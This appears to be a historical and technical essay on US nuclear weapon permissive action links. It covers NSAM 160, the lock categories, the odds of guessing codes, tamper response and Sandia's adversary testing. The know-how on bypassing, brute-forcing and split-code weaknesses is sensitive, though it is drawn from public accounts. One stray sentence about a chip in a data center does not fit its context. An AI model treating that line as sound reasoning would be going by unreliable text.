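Kennedy chose Option V and, on June 6, 1962, signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, which committed the government to buy locks for all nuclear weapons already in NATO commands or later sent there, whether for American or allied forces. The order also directed the Atomic Energy Commission to urgently study more advanced locks. McNamara was to submit an installation schedule "at the earliest feasible time", after consulting the State Department about the political problems of having some weapons assigned to allies and others to American forces.

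The order applied only to NATO, so it did not cover long-range missiles or bombers in the United States, or weapons in Asia and the Pacific. Wiesner had reviewed only weapons dispersed overseas, where the dispute over custody had begun. According to the Department of Defense's *Permissive Link for Minuteman* (1963), officials were still waiting for a feasibility report in August 1963 before deciding whether to put locks on the Minuteman missiles in the United States.

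Kennedy's order also did not say who would hold the codes. Wiesner had written that any level of command could hold them, and that the locks need not reduce readiness because headquarters could release the combination to the American custodian with the unit in an emergency. But once the custodian had the code, the lock would no longer restrain him or anyone able to force him to open it. How much the lock restrained a unit in the field therefore depended on how long headquarters waited to release the code.

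### Objections from the military and Congress

The Joint Chiefs had argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. By September 1962, their chairman, General Lyman Lemnitzer, accepted that locks were useful against misuse by other countries, but he opposed rushing to install them on weapons that only Americans could reach. He told the Joint Committee that communications would be unreliable in a nuclear war, and that American troops might be "disarmed in effect", unable to use their weapons because an explosion had destroyed a headquarters.

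The committee, whose inspection had led to the locks, now took much the same position. Holifield said that the administration had gone further than the committee's members expected. They had wanted a defense against saboteurs and seizure abroad, and thought that locks on weapons aboard American ships or in purely American custody would cause unnecessary delay. They had written to the president warning against installing locks on every system before the military had experience with any. They also objected to the principle of "uniformity" that White House, Defense Department and State Department officials had insisted on, and Holifield saw no reason to treat every NATO country alike.

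Holifield and Lemnitzer were mainly concerned about allies, but Wiesner's third objective explicitly included American forces. Pender had also worried about American forces when he read the Joint Chiefs' paper. Locks on allied weapons alone would have left an American commander able to start a nuclear war without the president's approval. This was a strong reason to choose Option V, despite the risk Lemnitzer described.

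Supporters of the locks also made a military argument. An enemy can easily attack weapons stored at a few guarded sites. Spreading the weapons among many units makes them harder to destroy but easier to seize or misuse. With locks, commanders could disperse the weapons in a crisis while the codes stayed at headquarters. This flexibility eventually helped persuade the services to accept the locks.

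The prospect of locks had already made dispersal easier to approve. In April 1962 the Defense Department asked to send about 1,000 more warheads to Europe for allied forces, which would bring the total to roughly 1,580 by July. Kennedy agreed on condition that the locks receive top priority, starting with the Jupiter missiles. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, explained the decision to members of the Joint Committee on May 1, according to the *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962). When Holifield asked about timing, Gilpatric said the shipments would go ahead before the locks were installed. The United States had already sold the allies the aircraft and missiles, he said, and would be acting in bad faith if it withheld the warheads. Senator Henry Jackson objected that this was proliferation rather than dispersal.

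The dispute also affected the name. Sandia's engineers had called the device a "prescribed action link", and Stevens recalled that the military services insisted on "permissive" during the studies of 1961. He saw the change as part of the argument between civilian and military officials over control. "Permissive" sounds as if the link lets the user proceed, rather than someone else dictating the action. The change may have been more gradual than Stevens remembered, since Stern was already talking about a "permissive link" in February 1961 and Holifield still used the old name in September 1962.

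### How long installation took

Sandia first won over officials in Washington. Cotter and Smith took prototypes to briefings there, carrying about 25 pounds of control boxes and batteries onto commercial flights from Albuquerque. They later helped military officers in Europe work out how to store and release the codes.

Wiesner had written that the locks were simple enough not to reduce the reliability of the weapons themselves. But in the field, the batteries and chargers that powered the control equipment began to fail. Stevens recalled that some officers thought civilians had forced the locks on the military, and now the equipment was unreliable as well. Two Sandia engineers, Ken Flynn and Gene Ives, went to Europe to help fix the problems and sent reports home so that designers could change the equipment. Their work eased some of the hostility, but Stevens wrote that military men scorned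 him personally over the locks, some after they had retired.

Early accounts of the schedule differ. At the May 1962 briefing, Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, expected work on the Jupiters to begin that summer and finish by the end of the year or the following fall. Wiesner's memorandum, four weeks later, gave June 1963 as the completion date for both the Jupiters and the allied alert bombs. Some weapons had locks by the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, but the Jupiters in Turkey did not. In March 1963 the White House gave the program the highest national priority, according to the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963). The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists a letter about a "modified installation" on various weapons, which the deputy secretary of defense sent to the White House in July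 1964, one month before Wiesner's final completion date.

Later accounts make it unlikely that every weapon in Europe had a lock by August 1964. Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the Air Force, wrote that during the Greek-Turkish crisis of 1974 the secretary of defense learned that many tactical weapons had no locks, and that the military needed two more years to install the rest. The original program may never have reached all the weapons it was meant to cover, or newer weapons may have arrived without locks. Reed's account puts completion in about 1976, twelve years later than Wiesner's estimate.

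Peter Stein and Peter Feaver reported in *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987) that about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had only mechanical locks in 1981. This could be consistent with Reed's date if he counted mechanical combination locks as permissive action links. Such locks remained on artillery shells, demolition charges, and Honest John and Nike Hercules missiles. In 1962 Wiesner had recommended combination locks only as an interim measure.

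## How the coded lock works

The electromechanical lock in Wiesner's memorandum began as Wilkes's pulse-operated switch for demolition charges. Stevens described the series of pulses that closed the switch as "a code, but not in a cryptographic sense." The pulses only had to differ from anything the charge would be exposed to in storage or transport, and nobody needed to hide them from the soldiers.

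Agnew's plan to use the switch as a lock needed little change to the hardware, but the series now had to be secret, and there had to be enough possible series that a guess would probably fail.

### Agnew's design

Agnew's memorandum of January 1961 described a lock in two parts, joined by a cable. One part was a connector that custodians could easily reach, for example on the warhead's protective cover. The other was a small decoder in a part of the weapon that was hard to reach. The decoder's output switch interrupted the arming circuits until the right signal arrived.

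With a lock of this kind, unlocking goes roughly as follows:

1. Headquarters releases the unlock code to the custodians.
2. The custodians plug a control unit into the weapon and enter the code.
3. The control unit sends the code to the decoder as electrical signals.
4. If the signals match the decoder's setting, its switch closes.

The weapon is then unlocked but not yet armed. It still needs the normal arming signals, and if it has an environmental sensing device, that device must detect the motion of a real delivery.

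Crews had to be able to reach the connector without taking the bomb apart in the middle of a war, but the decoder had to be inaccessible because an intruder who reached it might not need the code at all. Agnew's prototype relied on its location for protection, and later designers added protective skins and ways to disable the weapon. The lock broke the circuit at a point that blocked arming, rather than only the final firing signal, so a locked weapon could not build up the electrical energy that sets off the detonators.

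Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist, pieced together what he could about the locks from libraries and declassified documents. In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004), he drew a lesson for computer security from such designs, which is that designers should find the one path every use must take and block it. In a nuclear weapon that path is electrical, and the weapon's designers know where it runs. Agnew had to put the break in different places in different types of weapon because their electrical systems differed.

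Agnew also wanted a code that custodians could reset. If headquarters released the code during a crisis and nobody used the weapon, custodians could make the lock effective again by setting a new code. Without that feature, headquarters would have a strong reason to withhold the code until the last moment.

The lock also needs power, possibly after years in storage. By 1963 American officials had disclosed that they might use tiny generators that run on the heat from decaying plutonium-238. This is a different isotope from the plutonium that explodes in the weapon.

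### From combination locks to Category F

The government gave its coded switches category letters, and Wilkes's switch became Category A. The purely mechanical locks that Wiesner had recommended as a stopgap never received a letter. The table combines several public accounts, which do not always agree.

| Lock | Code length | Weapons | Limit on wrong codes | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
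| Mechanical combination lock | 3 digits at first, later 4 or 5 | Artillery shells, demolition charges, Honest John and Nike Hercules missiles | None reported | Two custodians could each hold part of the combination |
| Category A | 4 digits, or 5 in some accounts | Pershing missile | None reported | Portable control unit |
| Category B | 4 digits | Aircraft bombs and the Walleye glide bomb | On later models | Cockpit control; crews could check the code, change it and relock the weapon |
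| Category C | 6 digits | Uncertain | Yes | Possibly just a later version of Category B |
| Category D | 6 digits | B61 bombs, Lance missile, artillery shells | Yes | Six unlock codes, plus codes for training and for disabling the weapon |
| Category F | 12 digits | Uncertain | Yes | Otherwise similar to Category D |

The best official source for the table is the US Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975), a short declassified paper that covers the mechanical locks and Categories A, B and D. The paper was probably written a few years after 1975, the date in an archive's catalogue, because it mentions the Department of Energy, which Congress created in 1977, and the B61-5 bomb, which reached production late that year. The paper and most other accounts leave out Category C. This fits the suggestion that Category C was a variant of Category B, but it could also mean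 that no weapon in service had a Category C lock.

Accounts of the mechanical locks probably disagree because they describe successive models. A three-digit combination could not be divided evenly between two custodians, but with four digits each could hold half, an arrangement known as split knowledge. In the five-digit version, according to one account, both custodians knew the middle digit and each knew two of the others.

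Stevens notes that crews had to operate the Category A lock on the ground before they could commit the weapon to its target. That suited a missile, but a bomb's code had to arrive before takeoff. Category B needed fewer wires, which made it practical to control the lock from the cockpit. An aircraft could then leave a threatened base with its bomb still locked, and the crew could unlock it in flight if the code came by radio. The later B-1 bomber lacked this equipment, apparently to save money, so crews on alert unlocked the bombs before takeoff and relied on a separate coded switch in the aircraft to prevent the bombs' release.

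The Category D switch had six unlock codes, any of which would allow arming. Engineers originally designed it for the Lance, a short-range Army missile. Headquarters could give each missile one code shared with its battery, another shared with its battalion and a third shared with every Lance in Europe. One short message could then unlock a single battery and leave the rest locked. With a single-code lock, headquarters would have to choose in advance between a separate code for each small group, which would mean many messages in a large war, and one code for all the weapons, which would unlock far more than a small strike needs.

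Some newer locks also accept a training code, which produces a useful response without unlocking the weapon. This lets a crew rehearse the procedure without learning the real code.

### The odds of guessing a code

A four-digit lock has only 10,000 possible codes, so a patient intruder could try them all. A feature called limited try prevents this. The official definition, declassified in 1973, describes a coded switch that allows only a set number of attempts, after which there may be a delay or a lockout. Bellovin describes a harsher version in which the weapon permanently disables itself. Both descriptions could be right for different models.

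Suppose officials chose an n-digit code at random and the lock allows k attempts. An intruder who never repeats a guess covers k of the 10ⁿ possible codes, so the probability of success is:

P = k / 10ⁿ

The real limit on attempts is not public, so the table below uses ten as an illustration. Its last column shows how long trying every code would take on a lock with no limit, at one attempt every ten seconds.

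| Code length | Possible codes | Chance of success in 10 attempts | Time to try every code without a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 28 hours |
| 6 digits | 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 116 days |
| 12 digits | 1 trillion | 1 in 100 billion | About 317,000 years |

A four-digit lock without a limit on attempts would therefore delay a thief by about a day at most, even if the thief had no technical skill. With six digits, the delay is long enough that a search party might find the weapon. Twelve digits would defeat anyone entering codes by hand, but a machine might be much faster. If a lock accepted a thousand codes per second, a machine could try every six-digit code in about 17 minutes and every twelve-digit code in about 32 years. The limit on attempts prevents this because it applies however fast the codes are entered.

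Extra unlock codes make guessing easier. If a six-digit lock has six valid codes, ten attempts have about a 1 in 17,000 chance of success, compared with 1 in 100,000 if it has only one. This is still much more secure against guessing than a four-digit lock with one code, so the designers of Category D could allow several codes for flexibility.

Splitting a code between custodians protects less against one of them acting alone than against an outsider. Someone who holds two digits of a four-digit code has only 100 possibilities left, so ten attempts have a one-in-ten chance of success. Someone who holds half of a twelve-digit code has a million possibilities left, as many as an outsider faces with a six-digit code.

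A strict limit on attempts can also lock out the authorized crew. If a tired custodian gets each digit wrong one time in a hundred, a four-digit entry fails about 4 percent of the time and a twelve-digit entry about 11 percent. With only three attempts, and independent mistakes, a crew using the twelve-digit code would lock its own weapon about once in 700 uses. Ten attempts make that risk negligible and raise an intruder's chance of guessing the code only from three in a trillion to ten in a trillion, so a longer code lets designers allow more attempts. More attempts would not help if headquarters sent the wrong code, because the crew would enter that same code each time.

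### What is known about the cryptography

A lock that checks a code against a setting needs no cryptography, and there is no public evidence that the first coded switches used any. Don Cotter of Sandia wrote in 1987 that engineers had built cryptographic techniques into the circuits of newer coded switches and their controllers, but he did not explain what the techniques did.

Bellovin tried to determine from the open literature how the locks work, but ended his slides by admitting that he still knew nothing definite. He reports that the newest model contains a microprocessor and may still have a mechanical part. The rest of his account is mostly informed guesswork. He considered it plausible that the code controls switches on the electrical path, as in Agnew's memorandum, and that a protective skin keeps intruders away from them.

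Bellovin also considered a design in which the weapon stores information it needs for a detonation in encrypted form, and the unlock code is the key. A weapon locked by a switch already contains everything it needs to detonate, but removing this kind of lock would still leave the essential information encrypted. The information would have to be both essential and hard to work out by other means. Bellovin doubted that a modern weapon offers enough suitable information, and he found no published evidence that any lock works this way.

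Another advantage of public-key cryptography would be that someone who took a lock apart would find no secret that could unlock another weapon. Public-key cryptography uses a pair of mathematically related keys, one of which can be public. Headquarters could sign an order with its private key, and a lock holding only the public key could verify the signature.

Bellovin found no sign that the locks in service use this method, and thought it unlikely because their codes are so short. No known public-key system is secure with a key of 6 or 12 digits. The limit on attempts would not help, because an attacker could use the public key to test guesses on a separate computer. At a million guesses per second, checking all 12-digit keys would take less than 12 days. Bellovin reports that American engineers built a prototype public-key lock in the late 1980s but that the government did not deploy it.

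The system may include more than the digits that a crew enters, however. Bellovin pointed out that the order from the president or a deputy is longer than an unlock code. It could carry a digital signature and a key for decrypting unlock codes that a base already holds. This would not suit every force, because extremely low frequency radio, which can reach submerged submarines, carries about one bit per minute. A compact signature of 320 bits would take more than five hours to arrive.

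### The claim about Memorandum 160

Some cryptographers believe that Kennedy's order for the locks led the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, to invent public-key cryptography in the 1960s. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman introduced the idea publicly in 1976.

The story comes from a 1993 conference honoring Gus Simmons on his retirement from Sandia, where he had led work on defeating the laboratory's own use controls. Simmons said he had learned of public-key cryptography from Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American*. Minutes later Jim Frazer, a retired senior NSA cryptographer, told the audience that the agency had based its own invention of public-key cryptography on Memorandum 160, and Simmons agreed.

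Bellovin (1993) noticed the problem within weeks and asked on a mailing list why Simmons had not known about the technique if the agency had invented it for nuclear weapons. Simmons knew the memorandum well enough to supply its number. Secrecy between agencies could explain why he had not known about the invention at the time, but then his agreement with Frazer is weak evidence.

Matt Blaze, another cryptographer, asked the Kennedy Library for a copy of the memorandum, and the library had it declassified with some passages removed. The released text does not plainly describe public-key cryptography. Bellovin pointed to a sentence between two deletions, in which Wiesner predicted that the locks would "certainly deter unauthorized use by military forces". Bellovin suggested that this might have led to digital signatures, which would let investigators prove who had ordered a weapon's use.

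That reading relies heavily on the word "deter". Wiesner was comparing how well the available locks would work against different people, and a lock can deter a unit by making a weapon hard to use. He did not ask for proof of who gave an order. Bellovin also proposed a more practical origin. Someone has to put a secret code into each lock, and the NSA strongly disliked sending such secrets unencrypted. Public-key methods solve this problem, but again no released document shows that the agency found them while working on the locks. When someone raised the story on another mailing list, Bellovin (1999) answered "Yes and no" and added that the people behind the claim were reputable.

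The British claim is much better documented. In *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article from the NSA's own history center, Bomgardner credits James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ with secretly developing the method by 1973. He cites an internal NSA memorandum from October 1976, in which Andrew Arenth assessed the damage from Diffie and Hellman's publication and traced the version based on logarithms to a top-secret paper Williamson wrote in 1974. Arenth was writing for colleagues with clearances, so he would have had little reason to credit the British if he knew of an earlier American invention. He might not have known of one, and he was discussing one particular version of the method, so his memorandum does not rule out Frazer's story. But the main evidence for that story is Frazer's recollection, and Bomgardner's article mentions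 neither the locks nor Memorandum 160.

Even if Frazer was right, the invention came too late to be used in the first locks. Kennedy's order relied on switches that Sandia had already demonstrated, which used short numerical codes.

### Current American equipment

The modern lock is part of a larger system for creating, storing and changing codes. Sandia began replacing the equipment for this in the 1990s, and its new Code Management System went into operation for weapons in Europe in November 2001. According to Sandia Lab News, military users at headquarters and at bases in the field use the equipment to recode, lock and unlock weapons. It also protects the secrecy and authenticity of the messages that control the weapons. This is the clearest official evidence that cryptography is used around the locks, though it does not show how the lock inside a weapon checks a code.

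The system later spread beyond the military. *Labs Accomplishments* (2008), a Sandia National Laboratories publication, describes its introduction at Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and dismantle American nuclear weapons. An undated Sandia job advertisement lists the tasks the system supports: changing codes and keys, training, preparing weapons for deployment, assembly and disassembly, and replacing parts that wear out. Most of these are peacetime tasks. A weapon may spend decades in service without anyone unlocking it for use, but technicians still have to maintain it, and each task needs a procedure that does not leave the lock open or spread a working code.

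The advertisement refers specifically to air-delivered weapons. Strategic missiles and heavy bombers also have coded controls in the delivery system. According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's 2020 handbook on nuclear matters, missile crews on land cannot launch without a launch code from outside. Submarine crews also need a code from outside, and bomber crews need one for a circuit that prepares their weapons for arming. The department calls the submarine and bomber codes "authorization codes". They prove that an order is genuine, but they also work as unlock codes because the crew cannot proceed without them.

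The handbook's definition of a permissive action link includes cables and equipment outside the weapon. It says that most modern American versions contain a "multiple-code coded switch", the type that the State Department's paper described in Category D. The basic arrangement has therefore lasted for decades, although the electronics have changed. The handbook also says that not every weapon has every use-control feature. It does not specify which weapons have which features, including which lock is on the B61-12, a modernized version of the B61 bomb.

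## Tamper resistance and deliberate disablement

A long code and a limit on attempts protect a weapon only from someone who tries to open the lock. A person with a stolen weapon, tools and time might bypass the lock and work on the weapon directly. In the early 1960s American engineers began designing weapons that would ruin themselves if an intruder tried this.

### Picking and bypassing

In their 1987 study, Stein and Feaver distinguished picking a lock from bypassing it. Picking means working out the code, or getting the lock to open as if it had received the code. Bypassing means getting past the lock while it stays shut, as a car thief does by starting an engine without touching the ignition lock. They wrote that designers of the coded locks saw bypassing as the real challenge from the beginning.

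Designers can calculate the odds of guessing a code, but not the odds of bypassing the switch, which depend on the intruder's skill, tools, time and knowledge of the design. They also have to think of every way around the switch, because an intruder needs only one. A Sandia engineer found a way to pick the first coded switch, but designers could fix that by improving the switch, whereas protection against bypassing involved the layout of the whole weapon.

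Bellovin quotes a weapons designer who thought that bypassing a lock should be about as hard as removing a patient's tonsils from the wrong end. On this view, someone who knew exactly where the lock was would still have to get through the rest of the weapon to reach it.

### Hiding, burying and enclosing the switch

One of the first precautions was to put false markings on some locks to mislead anyone without the manual. These might have slowed a terrorist or an enemy soldier, but not custodians and maintenance crews, who had the manual or worked with people who did. One leaked copy would also have exposed the false markings on every lock of that type.

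Designers could also put the lock deep inside the weapon. Agnew had already proposed putting the decoder in a part of the weapon that was hard to reach. In the memorandum that the White House attached to Kennedy's 1962 order, Wiesner recommended building an improved electronic lock directly into the electronics of every future weapon. An intruder would then have to dismantle much of the weapon to reach the lock. This could not help the weapons already in Europe, where crews had to add locks to a finished design. According to Bellovin, bypassing the early locks was difficult but possible.

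A buried switch only delays intruders, because someone with drawings and a workshop can study the problem and try again. Later designers therefore enclosed the lock, or the whole weapon, in a protective skin, and the weapon disables itself if anyone penetrates the skin.

An intruder with a one-in-ten chance of success at each attempt has an 88 percent chance of getting through in 20 attempts if failures have no consequence. If the first failure ruins the weapon, the chance stays at 10 percent. The protection is weaker against an intruder who has several weapons of the same type. With five, the chance of opening at least one is 41 percent, or higher if the intruder learns from each failure.

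### The permissive arming and protection system

In 1961, Livermore began working on weapons that would disable themselves. According to Stein and Feaver, its scientists wanted interference with the lock to make the weapon unusable, and did not try to build an indestructible lock. Wiesner urged research on this kind of self-destruction in his May 1962 memorandum. Stevens attributed the request to Kennedy's order itself, but in that order Kennedy asked only for a study of more advanced locks.

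The project became known as the permissive arming and protection system. By mid-1963 the Atomic Energy Commission had moved it from Livermore to Sandia. Stevens refers to it as a "secure container system", which suggests that engineers were already thinking about enclosing the vital parts. Del Olson's division at Sandia, which had worked on weapon system safety, switched entirely to working on coded locks and the new protection system. Gene Ives led the section responsible for the whole system, and Max Newsom led the one that designed its components.

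Sandia had plenty of engineers to work on use control because atmospheric nuclear testing had ended and few new weapons were in development. Congress had also made vigorous weapons research a condition of the 1963 treaty that limited testing. Work on technology for future weapons grew from perhaps 10 or 15 percent of the laboratory's research and development to more than 40 percent, and use control was one of the main subjects of that work.

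However, the engineers had no performance specification for the protection system. An ordinary weapon component has a specification that lists what the part has to do and what conditions it has to withstand, but nobody had defined the threats to the protection system or the right response to each. A skin that stops a soldier with hand tools may not stop a foreign weapons laboratory, and the designers did not know which they were supposed to defeat. Sandia dealt with the problem partly by assigning other engineers to attack the designs.

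In 1965 Sandia completed the project, shelved the technology until a customer wanted it, and disbanded the design team. Stein and Feaver describe smoother progress, in which engineers had shown by 1964 that the approach worked and then perfected it for weapons with Category D and F locks. Both accounts can be true if the 1964 success involved prototypes and the military adopted the technology only with later weapons. In that case, the first locked weapons in Europe probably had no automatic defense against bypassing.

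### Destroying weapons before capture

Armies have long disabled guns they had to abandon, and by 1960 the United States had a similar plan for nuclear weapons. If an enemy was about to overrun a storage site, soldiers would set off explosive charges fastened to the outside of every weapon there. As a last resort, they would burn the weapons with liquid fuel. The Defense Department drafted a manual for these procedures in 1961.

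This plan, called emergency destruction, required no new parts inside the weapon, but it would have been dangerous for anyone nearby. The charges would set off the weapon's own high explosive and spread fine particles of plutonium oxide, which can cause cancer if inhaled. Carl Walske, who wrote the 1968 safety standards, had apparently also ordered the services to be able to destroy all the weapons at a site promptly on command. Stevens toured sites in Europe with him and watched troops practice. Their efficiency impressed Stevens, but he was later astonished at how much damage destroying all those weapons would do to the surroundings. Many of these sites were in the allied countries that the weapons were supposed to defend.

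Los Alamos had identified another danger in 1960, while answering a Defense Department agency's question about aircraft that carried several bombs. Even if a weapon's high explosive goes off without a nuclear detonation, the blast hits any weapons beside it. For certain bomb designs, the study raised the possibility that this would lead to a nuclear detonation. The engineers called the effect "POPCORN". An accident or emergency destruction could start it. Los Alamos extended the study to weapons in storage and transport, where many might be close together.

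In 1964 the Army became concerned about destroying large numbers of weapons at its storage sites. Sandia offered to develop a firing network that would set off the charges at intervals instead of all at once. The Army did not accept the offer, but Sandia continued developing the network until it had prototypes to evaluate. Officials studied the POPCORN problem again between 1975 and 1977, so the 1960s work had evidently not settled it.

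Emergency destruction also depended on people at the site acting in time. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the American commander in Turkey to destroy the Jupiter missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's permission. Burr recounts that Agnew advised the sentry in Germany to shoot the bomb, which was an improvised version of the same idea. The commander and the sentry would each have had to recognize an unauthorized launch and respond within minutes, perhaps against allied soldiers they worked with every day.

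### Command disablement and automatic response

Command disablement lets custodians make a weapon inoperable without blowing it up. In its 2020 handbook, the Department of Defense describes a system that a person activates by hand to disable essential components non-violently. The equipment can be inside or outside the weapon. On weapons with a Category D lock, custodians can also disable the weapon with one of the codes.

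Stevens defined command disablement as making one or more parts inoperable "for a time delay against a specific threat". A terrorist group might never manage to repair the damage, while a state with its own weapons laboratory might need only weeks or months.

The handbook separates this from what it calls an active protection system, which senses an attempt to reach the weapon's critical components and physically damages or destroys them without anyone giving a command. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of an earlier safety manual, also lists coded locks, command disablement and active protection as different features.

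| Method | What triggers it | Effect on the weapon | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency destruction | Soldiers set off external charges | The high explosive detonates and scatters plutonium | Danger to people nearby, and a possible nuclear detonation among closely stored weapons |
| Command disablement | A custodian activates it | Essential components stop working | Someone loyal has to act before losing control of the weapon |
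| Automatic tamper response | The weapon senses an intrusion | Critical components suffer physical damage | A fault or a mistake can trigger it |

Command disablement works well when custodians have some warning, such as when an enemy column is an hour away. It does not help if attackers kill the custodians in a surprise raid, or if the custodians themselves are the thieves. An automatic response still works in those cases, but only once someone starts to break in, so a group that captures an intact weapon could keep it as a bargaining chip or hand it to a state with better engineers. Disabling the weapon before it is captured makes it less valuable for both purposes. According to the handbook, not every American weapon has command disablement or active protection.

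### Why the owner can afford a weapon that ruins itself

An implosion weapon is easy to disable because it works only if the high explosive squeezes the core evenly from all sides and the electrical system fires the detonators at the right moment. American designers already use this sensitivity for safety, making a nuclear yield extremely unlikely if the explosive starts to detonate at a single point, as it might in a crash. A tamper response can therefore prevent a nuclear explosion by damaging a few components, without destroying the whole weapon.

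Guards also limit how long an intruder can work undisturbed. The Defense Department's security standard requires forces to keep unauthorized people away from nuclear weapons and, if that fails, to take any action necessary to regain control immediately. If troops can retake a site within 12 hours, a barrier that takes three days to defeat is good enough. A chip in its buyer's own data center would have no such guards.

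The third advantage is that the owner can repair the damage. Stein and Feaver wrote that a weapon disabled by its protection system had to go back to the weapons plant for reassembly. The United States has such a plant, with drawings, spare parts and trained workers, so it loses the use of the weapon only temporarily, while a thief without a plant may never be able to use it.

A thief would still have the fissile material, however. Stein and Feaver reported a belief that even someone with a set of drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not detonate a protected weapon without the code. But a capable state might recover the plutonium or enriched uranium, the hardest ingredients of a bomb to obtain, and build a weapon of its own. The government therefore still has to find a stolen weapon even if the weapon has disabled itself.

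### False triggers, maintenance and sabotage

A hard knock, an electrical fault or a careless technician can trigger an automatic response meant for intruders. Sandia and the military have not published figures on how often this happens, but a hypothetical example shows how rare it has to be. Suppose each weapon has a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of disabling itself by mistake. In a stockpile of 5,000, two or three weapons would do so each year. Over 20 years, about one weapon in 100 would fail this way, as many as the reliability goal of the early 1950s allowed for failures of all kinds. Real break-ins are presumably much rarer, so nearly every weapon that disabled itself would have done so by mistake.

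The harm from a false trigger depends on whether anyone notices. If crews check each weapon once a year, no more than about 1 in 2,000 will be disabled without their knowledge at any time, and they can replace those they find. Without checks, crews may discover the failures only when they try to use the weapons in a war. Faults with a shared cause would be worse than isolated ones. For example, a manufacturing defect that made the sensors too sensitive to cold could disable many weapons in the same week. Less sensitive sensors would reduce false triggers but make tampering harder to detect.

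Maintenance creates another difficulty, because technicians sometimes have to open the weapon without setting off its tamper response, and an insider might misuse the method they use. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), the current American order on the subject, requires workers to have protective features functioning as early as practicable during assembly and to keep them in place as late as practicable during disassembly. When those features are not in place, the weapon depends more on guards, procedures and the screening of workers. The order also requires inspectors to verify that use-control components in stockpiled weapons still meet their specifications and that nobody has altered them.

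The response also must not create a safety hazard, because it damages parts of a device that contains high explosive, possibly while technicians are standing next to it. The 1996 manual calls use control and safety "inseparable" and requires designers to assess each use-control feature against the safety requirements. Sandia's policy is to use separate hardware for the two, but separate parts in the same weapon can still affect each other. The 2026 order requires officials to document any compromise between use control and safety.

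An enemy could also trigger the disabling response to disarm the owner. General Thomas Power, who led the Strategic Air Command, raised a similar objection to a proposal for recalling or destroying missiles after launch. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, which regrets the lack of such a mechanism, quotes Power, via Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*, as warning of a "fail-disable potential" that knowledgeable agents could use to "dud" the missiles. Power was concerned about a signal sent to missiles in flight, but a saboteur could likewise exploit a disabling mechanism in a stored warhead.

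For a single weapon, this adds little to the danger, because a saboteur close enough to penetrate the protective skin could probably ruin the weapon anyway. The greater risk is that one action could disable many weapons, for example if someone stole a disabling code that many of them share or tampered with a component before it reached the factory.

The Department of Energy now treats "denial of authorized use" as a separate threat, alongside unauthorized detonation and theft. The term covers any unauthorized act that would prevent a weapon from working when the president orders its use. The 2026 order requires regular reviews of this risk, as well as protection against malicious parts in the supply chain.

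## How the locks were tested and what the evidence shows

Sandia tested its coded locks by having engineers try to defeat them. It called the designer a "whitehat", the attacker a "blackhat" and the work "blackhatting", or more formally adversary simulation. Most of what is public about the early tests comes from Stevens, who had not taken part in them but reviewed them in 1981 while preparing to take over the division that did this work.

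### Picking the first switch

Don Wilkes's electromechanical switch was noisy, and engineers at Sandia recognized that the sound might reveal the code. They sent prototypes to a National Security Agency facility in Washington, where an attempt to recover the code failed after about two weeks.

John Kane, who worked in the same division as Wilkes, did not accept this as proof that the switch was secure. After experiments that Stevens called "highly imaginative", Kane found a way to recover the code. If Sandia had stopped after the first attempt, its record would have correctly shown that the country's leading codebreakers had attacked the switch and failed, even though the switch had a serious weakness.

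### How attacking the locks became a regular job

Supporters of electromechanical and electronic designs then competed to supply the next switch. Kane kept attacking the electromechanical version, and Chuck Gross, a division supervisor who specialized in electronics, attacked the electronic one. The rivalry probably helped the testing, since a flaw in one design helped supporters of the other. Gross and the switch's designers both worked in Sandia's radar development department, where the laboratory's idea of blackhatting as a "loyal opposition" had originated.

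Sandia also hired outsiders to attack both leading technologies, because its own engineers were so specialized in nuclear weapons that they might all overlook the same weakness. Gene Ives, whose section was responsible for the locks and the new protection system, had two of his staff arrange the attacks. The Stanford Research Institute and a new local firm, Braddock, Dunn and McDonald, worked under contracts that ran from July 1963 to November 1965.

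Sandia also set up a "counter-effort" division, which under Gus Simmons made attacks on the protection system a permanent part of the work. The division was separate from the designers, but its members first had to learn how the switches worked, so Kane and an electronics specialist, who already knew the switches well, joined temporarily as tutors.

### Testing without a specification

Sandia created the division because the protection system had no performance specification. Without one, a blackhat could report whether an attack had worked so far, but not that the lock was good enough.

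Stevens distinguished two uses of such tests. In design analysis, testers look for weaknesses the designer can fix. In effectiveness assessment, they try to determine how much protection the finished design provides. Kane's result was valuable for design analysis because it revealed a specific flaw. It was much less useful for assessing effectiveness, because the time a Sandia switch expert needs to open a lock is a poor guide to how long a terrorist group or foreign laboratory would need.

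After 1968, safety engineers had the advantage of numerical limits for accidental detonation. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Workshop on U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety and Security* (2013), which summarizes a December 2012 meeting, repeats those limits but gives no equivalent figure for use control. The omission fits Stevens's doubt that such a number would mean anything.

Sandia shelved the finished protection system in 1965 because it had no customer. The laboratory had developed it before the Defense Department ordered any weapon that would use it, and Stevens thought there were essentially no creative new weapon projects between 1962 and the antimissile warheads of the late 1960s. Simmons's division began applying the lessons to work outside weapons.

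The early tests are limited evidence about the later weapons because there was a gap before the technology entered service. The blackhats of 1963 to 1965 attacked prototypes, and any later change to the electronics, layout or protective skin could have removed an old weakness or introduced a new one.

### Knowledge and independence

Kane's success made Stevens doubt that a tester must be independent of the designer, although that is the usual view and Stevens included independence in his definition of adversary simulation. Kane worked in the same division as Wilkes, while the unsuccessful attempt took place at a separate agency. Stevens suggested that "deep immersion" in the technology, in this case small electromechanical switches, might matter more than independence. Wilkes himself later joined the attacks on the advanced protection system.

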